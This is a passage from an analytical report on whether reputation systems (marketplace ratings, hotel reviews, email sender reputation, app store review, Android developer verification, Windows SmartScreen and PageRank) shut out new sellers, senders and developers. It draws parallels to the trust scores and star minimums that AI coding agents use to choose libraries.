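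Fan and colleagues estimate that new sellers' monthly revenue fell by 17% with each grade, but this figure is less reliable. Selling 5% more at prices 3% lower would raise revenue slightly. The revenue calculation counts a month without sales as one Chinese cent, which gives such months a lot of weight and may explain why the estimate shows a fall instead. They also suggest that price-cutting made new sellers less likely to survive, but that estimate is too imprecise to show whether it did. After a year, 22% of the new sellers were still trading, compared with 79% of the established ones.

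Taobao required sellers to upload a national identity card and a photograph of themselves holding it, so they couldn't easily escape a bad record by opening a new account. This weakened Friedman and Resnick's reason for putting newcomers at a disadvantage. New sellers were still at a disadvantage because buyers didn't know them and the score rewarded the number of past sales.

A score based on an average works differently. According to Fan and colleagues, Luca's study of the review site Yelp found that better ratings raised revenue for restaurants of every size. A restaurant can't usually improve its average by selling more meals at a discount, and a new one with 20 excellent reviews can outrank an old one with 2,000 mediocre ones. GitHub stars accumulate like Taobao's points, except that nobody can give a negative one.

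### How much evidence is enough?

Buyers may need little evidence to tell a good seller from a mediocre one. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) estimated that after 25 transactions, which bring about 17 ratings, eBay buyers could classify a seller correctly 95% of the time. The estimate comes from a simulation of 10,000 sellers, fitted to eBay's records and a survey of 1,000 online shoppers. On average, the shoppers thought a high-quality seller gives a good experience 88% of the time and a low-quality one 49%. A bad experience is therefore about 4.4 times as likely with a low-quality seller as with a high-quality one, so it takes two or three good experiences to offset it.

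If 25 uses are enough, a gate that requires 100 makes newcomers wait four times as long as necessary. In the invented example, lowering the threshold to 25 would cut the wait from 10 months to two and a half, or from 100 months to 25.

The number calls for caution because Hui and colleagues assume that buyers know a seller's entire history, including which sales went unrated, and interpret it correctly. Also, "low quality" in their study means mediocre rather than fraudulent, because eBay is good at blocking really bad sellers. Rare and serious harm takes far longer to detect. If a library corrupts one invoice in a thousand, there is a 97.5% chance that 25 invoices will all be processed correctly.

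New sellers can also take a long time to complete 25 transactions. The 141,138 sellers who first listed something on eBay in March 2011 averaged 24 transactions in their first year, but the busiest 5% accounted for most of them. The other 95% averaged about eight. Even if buyers learn quickly from each sale, they can still know little about most new sellers after a year.

### When reviews help the outsider

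Hotels provide the best evidence that a reputation system can help little-known businesses. Hollenbeck's *Online Reputation Mechanisms and the Decreasing Value of Chain Affiliation* (2018) compared the revenues of chain hotels and similar independent hotels. The chains earned more, but their advantage shrank by more than half between 2000 and 2015, and Hollenbeck attributes most of the decline to online reviews. According to Boutique Hotel News' *Online guest reviews ‘level the playing field’ for independent hotels*, the advantage fell from 25% to 6.9% in small markets, but only from 34.5% to 25.9% in dense urban areas.

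Hollenbeck treats the result as descriptive, since other things also changed over those 15 years. Skift reported on a Cornell study, led by Chris Anderson, that found better reviews helped branded and independent hotels equally. Both findings can be true, because Anderson measured what a higher rating does for a hotel that already has reviews, while much of what independents gained may have come from having reviews at all.

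Context7's trust score is like a hotel chain's name because it rates the organisation, while its benchmark score is closer to a guest review. Before online reviews, travelers could rely on a chain's name but had almost no information about an independent hotel. Reviews helped independent hotels by giving travelers evidence about each one.

### What keeps the way in open

A reputation system can help newcomers enter a market if it rates the individual product, uses a measure that a small producer can do well on, and requires no more evidence than the risk justifies. It shuts them out if it mostly counts past popularity and also determines which producers get seen. Even a well-chosen measure will exclude newcomers if they can't collect the evidence before they run out of money or patience.

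How long a newcomer is held back also depends on whether all users set the same threshold. Suppose that, of the 1,000 monthly requests in the earlier example, 2% still bypass every gate, 18% come from users whose gate requires 10 uses, and 80% come from users whose gate requires 100. The newcomer gets its first 10 uses in 10 months. It can then compete for 20% of requests, which brings it 10 uses a month, so it gets the other 90 in nine months. It reaches 100 uses after 19 months, compared with 100 months if every gate required 100 uses.

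The songs in Music Lab's ranked list could climb in a similar way. As van de Rijt points out, a song got almost as much exposure as the one just above it, so a better song could overtake the songs above it one at a time. Context7's star minimums could also let a library gain visibility gradually if different teams chose different minimums. If most teams copy Upstash's example of 1,000, a library with 100 stars will be no more visible to their agents than a library with none.

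## What has sender reputation done to new and small email senders?

Email providers have scored senders for at least twenty years, and the amount of spam gives them good reason to. Venkataraman, Sen and colleagues (2007), in *Exploiting Network Structure for Proactive Spam Mitigation*, counted 27 million spam messages and 1.4 million legitimate ones at one company's mail server over 166 days. A provider can deliver a few messages from an unknown sender and see how people react, whereas an AI agent that requires a minimum star count never tries a library below it.

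Suppose a new local news site emails a newsletter to 200 subscribers from its own server and a new domain (the name after the @ sign in its email address).

### How a provider judges a sender

The provider sees the IP address of the sending machine, a number that identifies it on the internet. It also sees the sender's domain, but anyone can put a false domain in the "From" line, so senders authenticate it. Under a standard called SPF, the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. Under DMARC, the owner publishes a policy for messages that fail these checks.

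A spammer can pass authentication checks with a newly bought domain, because authentication only establishes whose record a message belongs to. That record depends on how much mail the sender has sent and how often people have reported it as spam. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists IP addresses, domains, authentication and user feedback among the signals that Gmail uses.

*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes an early version of Gmail's system, and *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007) summarizes how it worked. Each authenticated domain had a score from 0 (all spam) to 100 (no spam), based on users' clicks and on how Gmail had classified the domain's earlier messages. Gmail treated mail from domains scoring below about 5 as spam, accepted mail from those above about 80, and used a statistical filter to decide the rest.

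When some large American internet providers were planning to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, Gmail's creator, Paul Buchheit, argued in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (2007) that a good reputation system could deliver wanted mail without punishing startups or nonprofits that couldn't pay. The success story he quotes from Taylor is eBay, whose score of 98.2 let its mail skip the filter. eBay already had a long record, so its case doesn't tell us much about startups.

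The system also had a weakness that matters more to newcomers. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, observed that many users hardly ever check their spam folder for mistakes. Suppose the filter wrongly puts 60 of the news site's first 200 emails in spam, and two subscribers rescue theirs. If the score is the percentage of mail that counts as wanted, the site scores 71 because the other 58 mistakes stay on its record. Its next issue then has to go through the same filter again.

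### What the rules now require

Gmail and Outlook.com set extra rules for domains that send their users more than 5,000 messages a day. Yahoo also has extra rules for bulk senders but refuses to publish a threshold, according to Egressif, a company that tracks these rules. The table draws on Google's *Email sender guidelines*, Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, Egressif's summary and Yahoo's FAQ.

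| Provider | Main duties of every sender | Extra duties of bulk senders |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | SPF or DKIM, matching network records for the server, an encrypted connection, spam reports below 0.3% | Both SPF and DKIM, DMARC, a "From" domain that matches the authenticated one, one-click unsubscribe for marketing |
| Yahoo | SPF or DKIM, spam reports below 0.3% | Much like Gmail's, including one-click unsubscribe for marketing |
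| Outlook.com | A valid network record for the server, a clear way to unsubscribe from lists, preferably a fixed IP address | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |

A newcomer can meet nearly all of these requirements on its first day, because they don't depend on age or popularity. The limit on spam reports is harder for a small sender to meet. If all 200 of the news site's subscribers use Gmail, a single report puts its spam rate at 0.5% for the day. Google doesn't say whether it makes allowances for such small numbers.

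Google's enforcement of the rules gives established senders some advantages. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, enforcement was gradual for existing bulk senders but is faster for new domains. The FAQ also limits help with delivery problems to bulk senders who meet every requirement. Read literally, this means the news site has fewer requirements to meet but can't get Google's help if its emails aren't delivered.

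### Why new senders have to start small

People can report spam only after they receive it, so if a provider let an unknown sender deliver a million messages at once, the first report would come too late to prevent the damage. Google therefore limits how much a sender can deliver in a given time, and advises senders to start with a small number of interested readers and increase volume slowly. Suddenly doubling the volume can lead to limits or a worse reputation. According to Twilio's *Yahoo email authentication and reputation*, Yahoo delays mail more often than other providers do when it departs from established patterns.

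This resembles the low-stakes start that Friedman and Resnick considered for newcomers. A spammer who can send only 50 messages a day from each new address earns very little, while an honest sender mainly loses time. Google gives no exact rate of increase, but if a sender can safely start with 50 messages and send 20% more each time, it takes 26 increases to pass 5,000. A daily newsletter gets there in less than a month, while a weekly one needs half a year. Google also says that daily senders can increase their volume faster. The gradual start would hardly affect the news site, which has 200 subscribers, but a publisher who launched with 5,000 people already signed up would have to wait before emailing them all.

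Microsoft's *Improve your spam reputation* estimates that a new IP address can reach full volume within a couple of weeks if few people complain. It can take less time if the address belongs to an authenticated domain with a good record, because the address inherits some of that record. But the process works only if the early messages reach people. In a comment under an Outlook.com announcement from Microsoft, a sender with a new domain and full authentication said its mail wasn't reaching inboxes, which made it hard to build any reputation.

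### A day's wait for new domains

Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists, treats every new domain as a risk for one day. Its *Zero Reputation Domains (ZRD) boost against fraud & phishing on your network* (2018) explains that newly registered domains and previously dormant ones go on a list for 24 hours, then come off unless other tests have found them malicious. Networks that use the list can block a new domain's website as well as its mail.

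The news site can avoid all this by registering its domain two days before the first issue. Criminals could wait too, but according to Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2024), many use a domain immediately so that nobody has time to examine it or take it down. Making them wait gives researchers and registries that time.

Estimates of the share of new domains that are malicious depend heavily on definitions. One industry count for 2025 classed about 25% of 100.8 million "newly observed" domains as malicious or suspicious. A suspicious domain hasn't necessarily harmed anybody, and a newly observed one may be old. Spamhaus's figures suggest a lower share. Between April and September 2024, it saw 36.4 million new domains (newly registered or newly observed) and listed 1.8 million domains as malicious or suspicious, based on signals such as ownership, hosting and links to spam or fraud. Some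 of the listed domains weren't new, so Spamhaus listed at most 5% of the new ones in that period, though it may have caught others later. Spamhaus's *Domain Reputation Update April* (2025) reports 43.5 million new domains and a 48.3% rise in listings for the same months of 2025.

With the 10% admission threshold from the earlier example, a gatekeeper who believed the 5% figure would admit every new domain, and one who believed the 25% figure would refuse them all. A mail filter needs to know the risk among domains that send mail on their first day, which neither figure measures. Spamhaus considers such early use a strong warning sign but gives no figure for the risk.

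Listing rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the domain's ending. In the 2024 figures, there was one listing for every five new domains ending in .top, but only one for every 156 ending in .de (Germany). A filter that used these rates would be more lenient with a new German publisher using .de and stricter with an honest one that had chosen .top because it was cheap.

### When a temporary refusal doesn't end

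A 24-hour wait is easy to plan around because everyone knows when it ends. Greylisting, an older technique, is usually even less disruptive. The receiving server answers an unfamiliar sender with a temporary error. A properly run mail server keeps the message and tries again later, while simple spamming programs often give up. The news site's emails would arrive a little late, but its staff wouldn't have to do anything.

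Temporary refusals are much worse when they go on indefinitely. On February 23, 2026, Microsoft's servers began refusing a lot of legitimate mail, with an error message that gave the reputation of the sender's IP address as the reason. *Delayed email to Microsoft* (2026), by the small email host MXroute, reports that over 17 hours Microsoft accepted 46,549 of the host's messages but kept putting off 3,256 others, about 6.5% of the total. MXroute passed those to another company's servers to keep trying to deliver them.

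Many of the affected senders were neither new nor reckless. In the discussion *All Sending IPs Temporarily Rate Limited* (Devops Titan, 2026), one person described a server that sends dozens or hundreds of book reminders at a time for Estonian public libraries each morning. Another sent a few hundred business emails a day, and Microsoft support had told them nothing was wrong with their addresses. Large services had the same problem. SparkPost's *Microsoft Mail Delivery Delays and Temporary Rejections* (2026) described it as industry-wide and reported that Microsoft had made further changes on February 26 to fix it.

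The incident is therefore poor evidence of bias against newcomers, but it shows how much a sender's options depend on its size. SparkPost could take customers' cases to Microsoft, and MXroute had a backup. The news site, running a single server, would have had neither option. But even a medium-sized company can struggle to get a block lifted. In March, customers of the British internet provider Zen had trouble sending mail to Outlook and Hotmail for more than a week while Zen asked Microsoft to unblock its servers, according to ISPreview's *Microsoft Domain Blacklist Causes Email Problems for UK ISP Zen Internet* (2026).

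### Good senders who look new

Age is a useful signal in email because most legitimate mail comes from senders who keep using the same IP addresses. Venkataraman and colleagues looked at IP addresses whose mail was at most 20% spam. Only 5% of these addresses appeared on ten or more days, but that 5% sent almost 87% of the group's legitimate mail. Most spam came from addresses that soon disappeared.

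The same figures are less encouraging for small senders. Trusting only addresses seen on ten or more days would cover most of the good group's legitimate mail but leave 95% of the group's addresses untrusted. Many of those addresses probably weren't new. The server had about 700 mailboxes, so a small firm that wrote to someone there twice in six months would have looked short-lived. Gmail receives far more of each sender's mail, so it should recognize more of these senders.

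Venkataraman and colleagues also tried judging an unknown address by its neighbors, the other addresses in the same part of the network. This worked well for spotting spam, over 95% of which came from neighborhoods where more than 90% of the mail was spam. It was much worse at recognizing good senders. About 70% of legitimate mail came from addresses that sent little spam, but only about 45% came from neighborhoods that sent little spam. With a strict limit on spam, this method could misjudge up to 20% more of the legitimate mail than judging each address separately. The researchers therefore recommend using these records to decide which mail an overloaded server should process first, instead of throwing suspected spam away. In their simulations, this tripled the amount of legitimate mail that got through.

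*Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2009) describes a later system that needed hardly any history from the sender. SNARE used clues available as soon as a machine makes contact, such as its distance from the recipient, the time of day, which organization runs its network and how many nearby addresses also send mail. It caught about 70% of spammers and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.3% of legitimate senders, making it about as accurate as the blocklists of the time.

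So a reputation system can judge senders who have no track record, but not necessarily on their own conduct. The news site could look bad because it rents a cheap server from a company whose other customers send spam. A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for a small group. If newcomers sent 1% of legitimate mail and suffered all the errors, an overall error rate of 0.3% would mean losing 30% of their mail. Hao and colleagues don't report errors for newcomers separately. They did find that exempting the networks with the most misjudged senders cut the error rate from about 0.2% to 0.14%, so the errors were at least partly concentrated. They also treated the security company McAfee's existing scores as correct, so SNARE could have copied any unfairness in those scores without it counting as an error.

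### Giving up on an independent server

Some blocklists cover whole ranges of IP addresses. A reader from a New Zealand business commented on APNIC's *Email is getting harder to self-host. Or is it?* (2024) that the business's own address was clean but the surrounding range of 8,192 addresses was blocked.

In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, Fenollosa (2022) blames blocking by big providers for the decision to move to a large provider. Fenollosa had used the same IP address for ten years, reports never sending spam from it, and had set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but big providers still didn't deliver the mail. After ten years this was no longer a cold start, so more patience would probably not have helped. Fenollosa proposes bans that start at ten minutes and grow to a day, a week and a month if the spam continues. Providers would also stop blocking whole IP ranges and let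 legitimate senders appeal, even for a fee.

Others still manage to run their own mail servers, including LWN, a news site about Linux. Its editor daroc (2026), in *Forwarding services*, mentions "some challenges" but values the control over how LWN writes its notifications and handles failed deliveries. APNIC's article points out that authentication isn't very hard to set up, and that some people blame delivery failures on a lack of skill.

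Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain Fenollosa's case. But LWN is an established site with technical staff, so a new publisher's experience may be quite different. These accounts can't show how often competent newcomers fail, especially since people whose mail arrives have little reason to write about it.

Fenollosa calls email an oligopoly but gives no market shares. Even exact shares wouldn't show how much of the concentration is due to filtering, because people also choose large providers to avoid the cost and trouble of maintaining a server. Fenollosa had accepted that trouble for 23 years and stopped self-hosting because of delivery problems, so filtering was probably the deciding factor in that case. A fairer test for newcomers would be to send the same authenticated messages from new independent servers and through established services, and compare how many reach the inbox.

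### Renting a reputation

The news site can avoid most of these problems by paying a delivery service to send its newsletter from IP addresses that already have a good record. Many customers usually share each address. As OnVoard explains, customers control their own content and subscriber lists, while the service decides which addresses they use and deals with customers who send spam. A good service can get a newcomer's mail delivered from the first day, though this isn't guaranteed. Google doesn't accept requests from such services to exempt their mail from filtering. If a shared address reaches its sending limit, every customer using it has to stop sending.

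The news site now depends on a company that can raise its prices or close the account. Leaving is easier if the site signs its mail with its own domain, because Gmail can then build up a record for that domain, which the site keeps if it switches services. Devops Titan's delivery service adds its own signature when a customer hasn't set one up, which is convenient but does less to build a reputation the customer can take elsewhere.

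Context7 scores the account, so the author of the invoice library could similarly borrow a reputation by moving the library to a respected organization's account. An author who later left with a copy of the code would have to start again without that reputation.

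## What do app review and download warnings cost new developers?

A harmful app can do more damage than an unwanted email, because it may be able to read files or record passwords. The companies that control phones and computers therefore review apps or warn users about them. If the developer of the invoice library turns it into an app for iPhone, Android and Windows, Apple will review the app before it can appear in the App Store. Google also checks who made it. On Windows, the main obstacle is a warning that Microsoft shows when people open a file that few others have downloaded.

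The Windows warning is the only one of these checks that depends directly on popularity. A first-time developer can pass Apple's review or Google's identity check without a track record, although Google Play has an extra test for newer accounts.

### What Apple's rejections can't tell us

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The rejections included over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates (MacRumors, *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats*, 2026). So developers still face review when they update an approved app.

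Apple cited its performance guidelines most often, about 1.35 million times. These cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features. Legal guidelines came next with about 496,000 citations, followed by design guidelines with about 416,000. The design guidelines include rules against spam, copycats and apps that do too little. An honest newcomer could have trouble with the copycat rule in a crowded field like invoice reading, but none of these categories is about the developer's history.

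Apple counts submissions, and a developer may submit the same app many times, so two million rejections may represent fewer than two million lost apps. A thousand rejections could come from a thousand honest developers who each failed once, or from 50 fraudsters who each tried 20 times. "New apps" also include apps from large companies that have published in the store for years. The figures leave out developers who expected a rejection and never submitted.

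Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection, equal to about 18% of the year's rejections. That isn't an error rate either, because some developers will have fixed a real fault. Others may have persuaded a reviewer that there was no fault, and only their rejections were false positives.

Apple publishes the number of appeals against removals from the store, but not against rejections. In 2025, developers filed 26,305 removal appeals, and Apple restored 423 apps (1.6%). It also received 10,127 appeals over terminated accounts and restored 499 (4.9%). Apple says most of these cases involve fraud or illegality, which may well be true, but the reversal rate would also be low if Apple seldom admitted mistakes. A separate complaints system for European businesses received only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, according to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal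 complaint-handling system*. Those also concerned restricted apps and closed accounts, so they don't show how app review affects first-time developers.

A direct test would be to submit equivalent apps from new and established accounts and compare the approval rates. Without such a test, it's impossible to say whether Apple's reviewers treat newcomers more harshly.

Getting found may be a bigger problem for the invoice app than getting approved. In an average week of 2025, 164,436 apps appeared among the top ten results in at least 1,000 App Store searches. That is less than 8% of the 2.17 million apps in the store.

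### Twelve testers for two weeks

Google Play requires developers with personal accounts created after 13 November 2023 to test an app with at least 12 people before releasing it to the public. Google's *App testing requirements for new personal developer accounts* specifies that all 12 must stay in the test for 14 days in a row. The developer then applies for permission to publish and answers questions about the testers' feedback and what changed as a result. Google usually decides within a week, so the process takes about three weeks if nothing goes wrong. Google can ask for more testing if the testers hardly used the app.

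Whether a developer is exempt from testing depends on when they opened their account, regardless of their record. Someone who opened a personal account in October 2023 and never published anything is exempt, but someone who joined a month later is not, even after publishing five good apps. Google's wording suggests that each new app needs its own test, though updates to a published app don't.

Finding 12 testers is easy for a developer with colleagues or an online following, but harder for someone working alone. If each tester has a 10% chance of dropping out within the two weeks, a developer who recruits exactly 12 has a 28% chance of keeping them all. Recruiting 15 raises the chance of keeping at least 12 to 94%.

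The rule Google (2023) announced required 20 testers. Many independent developers complained, and Google later reduced the number to 12, Android Authority reported. Google justified the rule by saying that apps whose developers use its testing tools get, on average, three times as many installs and three times as much engagement. But developers who test carefully probably also put more work into everything else, and they may have larger budgets, so the comparison doesn't show how much compulsory testing would improve a reluctant developer's app.

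Google also says the process helps keep out malware and fraud. It may stop careless fraudsters, but companies such as BetaTesting sell packages of testers to developers who need to meet the requirement. A criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars can afford such a package more easily than a student with a free app.

Even so, this requirement is much easier to meet than a minimum of 1,000 stars. The developer knows exactly what to do, can recruit testers without being visible in the store, and can finish in weeks.

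The cutoff date would also make a good natural experiment. Researchers could compare how many people who opened personal accounts just before and just after 13 November 2023 had published an app a year later. Google announced the rule that month, so few people would have had time to open an account early to avoid it. For now, the evidence about entry consists of developers' complaints, which show that the rule was unpopular but can't be used to estimate how many apps it prevented.

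### Android's identity check

Google is extending identity checks beyond its own store. Android users have always been able to sideload apps, which means installing them from a website or another source outside the phone maker's official store. Under Google's developer verification programme, an app will have to come from a registered developer to install normally on certified Android devices, which are those Google has approved to carry its apps and services.

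Google's *Android developer verification* describes how developers open an account, prove their identity and register each app's unique name. To prove they own an app, they upload a copy signed with their private key, a secret code that lets phones check that an update comes from the same source as the original.

Individuals may have to supply a government photo ID and proof of address, according to Google's *Android Developer Verification*. Organizations need registration papers and a representative's photo ID. They also need a business identifier called a D-U-N-S number, which is free but can take up to 28 days to arrive, as Google's *Frequently asked questions* explains. Developers have three main ways to distribute an app:

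| Route | Fee | Government ID | Who can install the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | $25 | Usually | Anyone |
| Limited distribution, for students and hobbyists | None | No | People using up to 50 authorized devices |
| No registration | None | No | People who turn on the "advanced flow" or install from a computer with a developer tool called ADB |

Google designed the advanced flow to interrupt scammers who talk a victim through an installation over the phone. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. After verifying their identity with a fingerprint, face or PIN, they can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely, though they still see a warning with each app.

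A user has to go through this only once, so it is a much bigger obstacle to installing the first unregistered app they want than the second. But if they choose the seven-day option, updates to their unregistered apps, including security fixes, will fail after that.

Android's developer verification rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). So far they cover only seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, so sideloading hasn't changed yet, even in those four countries. Google will start applying the rules worldwide in January 2027, again beginning with the seven stores, and will extend them to every source of apps over several months. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026)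 also reports that Google raised the limit for hobbyists from 20 devices to 50.

According to Google, registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs. That is reassuring for users but is weak evidence about newcomers, because a few very popular apps make up so many installs. A million little-used apps could be unregistered and still account for less than 1% of installs.

### Is the malware evidence good enough?

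Google (2025) reported finding over 50 times more malware in apps sideloaded from the internet than in apps on Google Play. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) gives a figure of over 90 times. Google gives no underlying counts in either announcement and doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of installs.

Even if sideloading is 90 times as dangerous, we can't infer from that how much identity checks will help, because Google also reviews and scans the apps on Google Play. It would be more useful to compare identified and anonymous developers who distribute apps in the same way.

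The average also gives almost no information about careful sources within the sideloaded group. Suppose 1,000 of every million sideloaded installs are malicious, and one install in 20 comes from a well-run catalogue with no malware. Leaving out that catalogue would raise the rate for the rest only to about 1,053 per million, so Google could find its 90-fold difference whether or not the catalogue contained malware.

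Google has a better argument for linking each app to a person, which is that it makes whitewashing (returning under a new identity to escape a bad reputation) harder, though criminals may still borrow or buy identities. The link should also weaken the case for making newcomers prove themselves before they are trusted, but developers with new personal accounts on Google Play have to complete the 12-person test even after an identity check.

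### Why F-Droid can't simply register

The strongest opposition comes from F-Droid, a non-profit catalogue of free and open-source Android apps. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) describes how F-Droid reviews apps to keep out advertisements and trackers. F-Droid therefore screens apps too, but based on what they contain.

F-Droid says it can't make volunteer developers register with Google. It says it can't register their apps itself either, because that would amount to taking exclusive distribution rights. It expects Google's registration programme to end F-Droid and similar projects in their current form.

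Google has addressed some of these problems. It has published a guide to registering apps from open-source catalogues, and says that registering one takes less than ten minutes. It also lets a developer register several signing keys for one app, which should help where F-Droid and the developer each sign their own copy. But these measures only help if the developer is available and willing to register. If a volunteer finished a useful app years ago and no longer answers messages, there may be no one else who can register it. Google also warns that a developer who has lost the signing key can't register the app. Developers without an eligible key can instead choose a new app name or ask for an additional review.

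F-Droid also doubts that the programme is needed. Heise's *F-Droid* reports its arguments that malicious apps have repeatedly turned up on Google Play and that Android already has a malware scanner, Play Protect. Malware has indeed appeared on Google Play, but this doesn't refute Google's comparison, because a store can contain some malware and still be much safer than the alternative. The argument about Play Protect doesn't address whitewashing.

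Some of the criticism overstates the change. The campaign Keep Android Open tells developers they can no longer share an app with friends and family without first seeking Google's approval. They can still do so with ADB or the advanced flow, and a limited account requires signing up with Google but no government ID. In *Android is almost dead*, Holwerda (2026) worries that a browser from F-Droid could suddenly stop working. Google describes blocking installs and updates, not disabling apps that people already have. But a browser that stops getting security fixes soon becomes unsafe, so the worry has some basis.

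The developers of LineageOS, an independent version of Android, take a calmer view. In a passage quoted in *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026), they write that fraud is a real problem and that restricting developers is "a convenient side effect" of this way of solving it. They also relay the critics' concern that Google will be able to block any developer worldwide, which applies to incumbents as much as newcomers. For a newcomer willing to show ID, the programme adds a small fee and some paperwork. It is a much greater burden for someone who needs to stay anonymous, such as the developer of an app for dissidents, and 50 devices won't be enough for them.

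The programme is too recent to have produced evidence about whether it affects how many new developers enter the market. The first phase won't provide much, because it covers stores where most developers had already registered. The change to sideloading in 2027 will provide more, especially if researchers record how many new apps appear on F-Droid each month before and after it.

### How Windows treats an unfamiliar file

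Microsoft SmartScreen is much closer to the trust scores that AI agents use. Suppose the author puts the Windows version of the invoice app on the project's website.

1. A user downloads the installer with a browser, which attaches a hidden mark showing that the file came from the internet.
2. When the user opens it, Windows computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. It sends this to Microsoft along with details of any digital signature.
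3. Microsoft checks whether it knows the file or its signer. It blocks known malware and lets files with a good reputation run.
4. If Microsoft has too little information, the user sees a large message saying "Windows protected your PC". To continue, they have to click "More info" and then "Run anyway". On a work computer, an administrator may have removed that option.

The warning goes away once enough people have used the file without trouble. Microsoft doesn't publish how many users that takes, so the developer can't tell how long it will last. The warning also creates a cold start problem because it turns away some of the people whose use would help remove it.

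Each new version has a new hash, so without a signature the author has to build a reputation again at every release. A code-signing certificate links the releases to one publisher, whose good record can carry over, but it doesn't remove the first warning. Microsoft used to trust programs immediately if they had a more expensive "extended validation" certificate, but it ended that advantage in 2024.

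In an invented example, the warning disappears after 1,000 people have run a file. The invoice app gains 250 users and puts out a new release every month. If the releases are unsigned, each one reaches only 250 users before the next replaces it, so the warning never disappears. If they are signed with a certificate that carries its reputation from one release to the next, the warning disappears after four months, or eight if it scares off half the users. An unsigned program with 100,000 users a day would reach 1,000 in about 15 minutes.

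Package installers such as npm and pip don't normally add the hidden mark, so SmartScreen rarely affects the components that coding agents install. It matters more for finished programs that people download themselves.

### What a signature costs a volunteer

A commercial code-signing certificate typically costs a few hundred dollars a year. Since 2023, industry rules have required developers to keep the signing key on secure hardware, which means buying a device or renting an online service. Certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 460 days. If reputation doesn't carry over to a replacement certificate, an app that took eight months to lose its download warning would show the warning about half the time.

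Microsoft sells a cheaper signing service. In 2025 it cost about $10 a month and was open to individual developers only in the United States and Canada. Developers elsewhere could use the Microsoft Store, which has dropped its registration fee for individuals. Microsoft signs Store apps that use its own package format, so they avoid the SmartScreen warning, but they have to pass Microsoft's review.

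The SignPath Foundation signs open-source programs for free. It checks that an automated system built the program from the public source code, and the foundation's name appears as the publisher. A volunteer doesn't need to buy a certificate or handle the key, and may benefit from the reputation of other projects it signs. But the foundation asks that a project already be maintained and released, so the first version will usually be unsigned. Certum, a Polish certificate company, sells discounted certificates to open-source developers who would rather have their own name on the program.

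There don't seem to be any public figures on how many users abandon a program at the SmartScreen warning, or how many developers stop distributing for Windows because of it. Microsoft could find out by randomly removing the warning for some unfamiliar programs that have passed its malware scans.

### Paying once or paying every time

These fees are small for a company but can matter to someone who earns nothing from an app. Over five years, Android's full registration costs $25, Apple's developer membership costs $495 ($99 a year), Microsoft's signing service costs about $600, and a $300 certificate renewed every year costs $1,500.

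Money is only part of the difference, because some of these gates return much more often than others:

| Gate | Does history matter? | When does the developer face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's app review | Not in the published categories | Each new app and update |
| Google Play's testing rule | Yes, the account's creation date | Each new app |
| Android developer verification | No | Once, plus a short registration for each app |
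| SmartScreen, unsigned program | Yes, downloads of that file | Each release |
| SmartScreen, signed program | Yes, the signer's record | Until the signer has a good reputation |

A recurring barrier can change how developers behave after they enter, while a one-time barrier mostly affects whether they enter at all. For example, a developer with an unsigned Windows program can reduce the warnings by releasing less often, which gives each version more time to build up downloads. But releasing a security fix will bring the warning back, even if it has only just disappeared.

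## Does search ranking hold back new sites and small publishers?

Most people click on one of the top search results, so a search engine can leave a new site unseen just by ranking it low. Users who get a SmartScreen warning at least know that the program exists.

Google built its early ranking on links, treating a link to a page as a sign that somebody valued it. But people can link only to pages they have found, and they find many pages through search engines. A page that ranks well therefore gets more attention, which brings it more links and raises its ranking further.

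### How links attract links

Google's original measure was PageRank. In the form given by Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, a page's score is

*d* + (1 − *d*) × (*PR*₁/*c*₁ + *PR*₂/*c*₂ + …)

Each *PR* is the score of a page that links to the page being scored, each *c* is the number of links on that linking page, and *d* is a small constant. If *d* is 0.15, a page without any incoming links scores 0.15. One link from a page that scores 6 and contains 10 links raises this to 0.66. If the linking page also contained 10 links but had no incoming links itself, the score would rise only to about 0.16, so new pages gain little from linking to each other.

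Cho and Roy downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared 7.8 million pages that appeared both times. The 20% of pages with the most links gained over 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none. However, the next 20% below the top group had a larger percentage increase in links than the top group did. Good pages would also attract links without search engines, so these figures can't show how much of the gap is due to search.

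### A 66-fold delay and where it comes from

Cho and Roy used a model to isolate the effect of search. Let *P* be the share of web users who like a page and *Q* the share who would like it if they saw it. Popularity grows at the rate

*rP*ᵏ(*Q* − *P*)

where *r* is a constant and *k* determines how strongly visits depend on popularity. If people find pages only by following links, *k* is 1, so a page that 90% of users like gets nine times as many visits as one that 10% like. If people find pages only through search, Cho and Roy estimate from click records and PageRank data that *k* is 9/4. The more popular page then gets 140 times as many visits.

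The model started with a page that everybody would like (*Q* = 1) but only one user in 100 million had discovered. The page became popular in under 25 units of time when people followed links and in 1,650 when they searched, 66 times as long.

That number depends heavily on the starting point. Solving the same equation for other starting points, with everything else unchanged, gives these times:

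| Users who like the page at the start | Following links | Searching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 23 | 1,650 |
| 1 in 10 million | 21 | 93 |
| 1 in 1 million | 18 | 5 |

With one early fan per million users, the page becomes popular sooner with search than without it. In the model, then, search delays good newcomers that start with almost no following and speeds up those that start with a little more.

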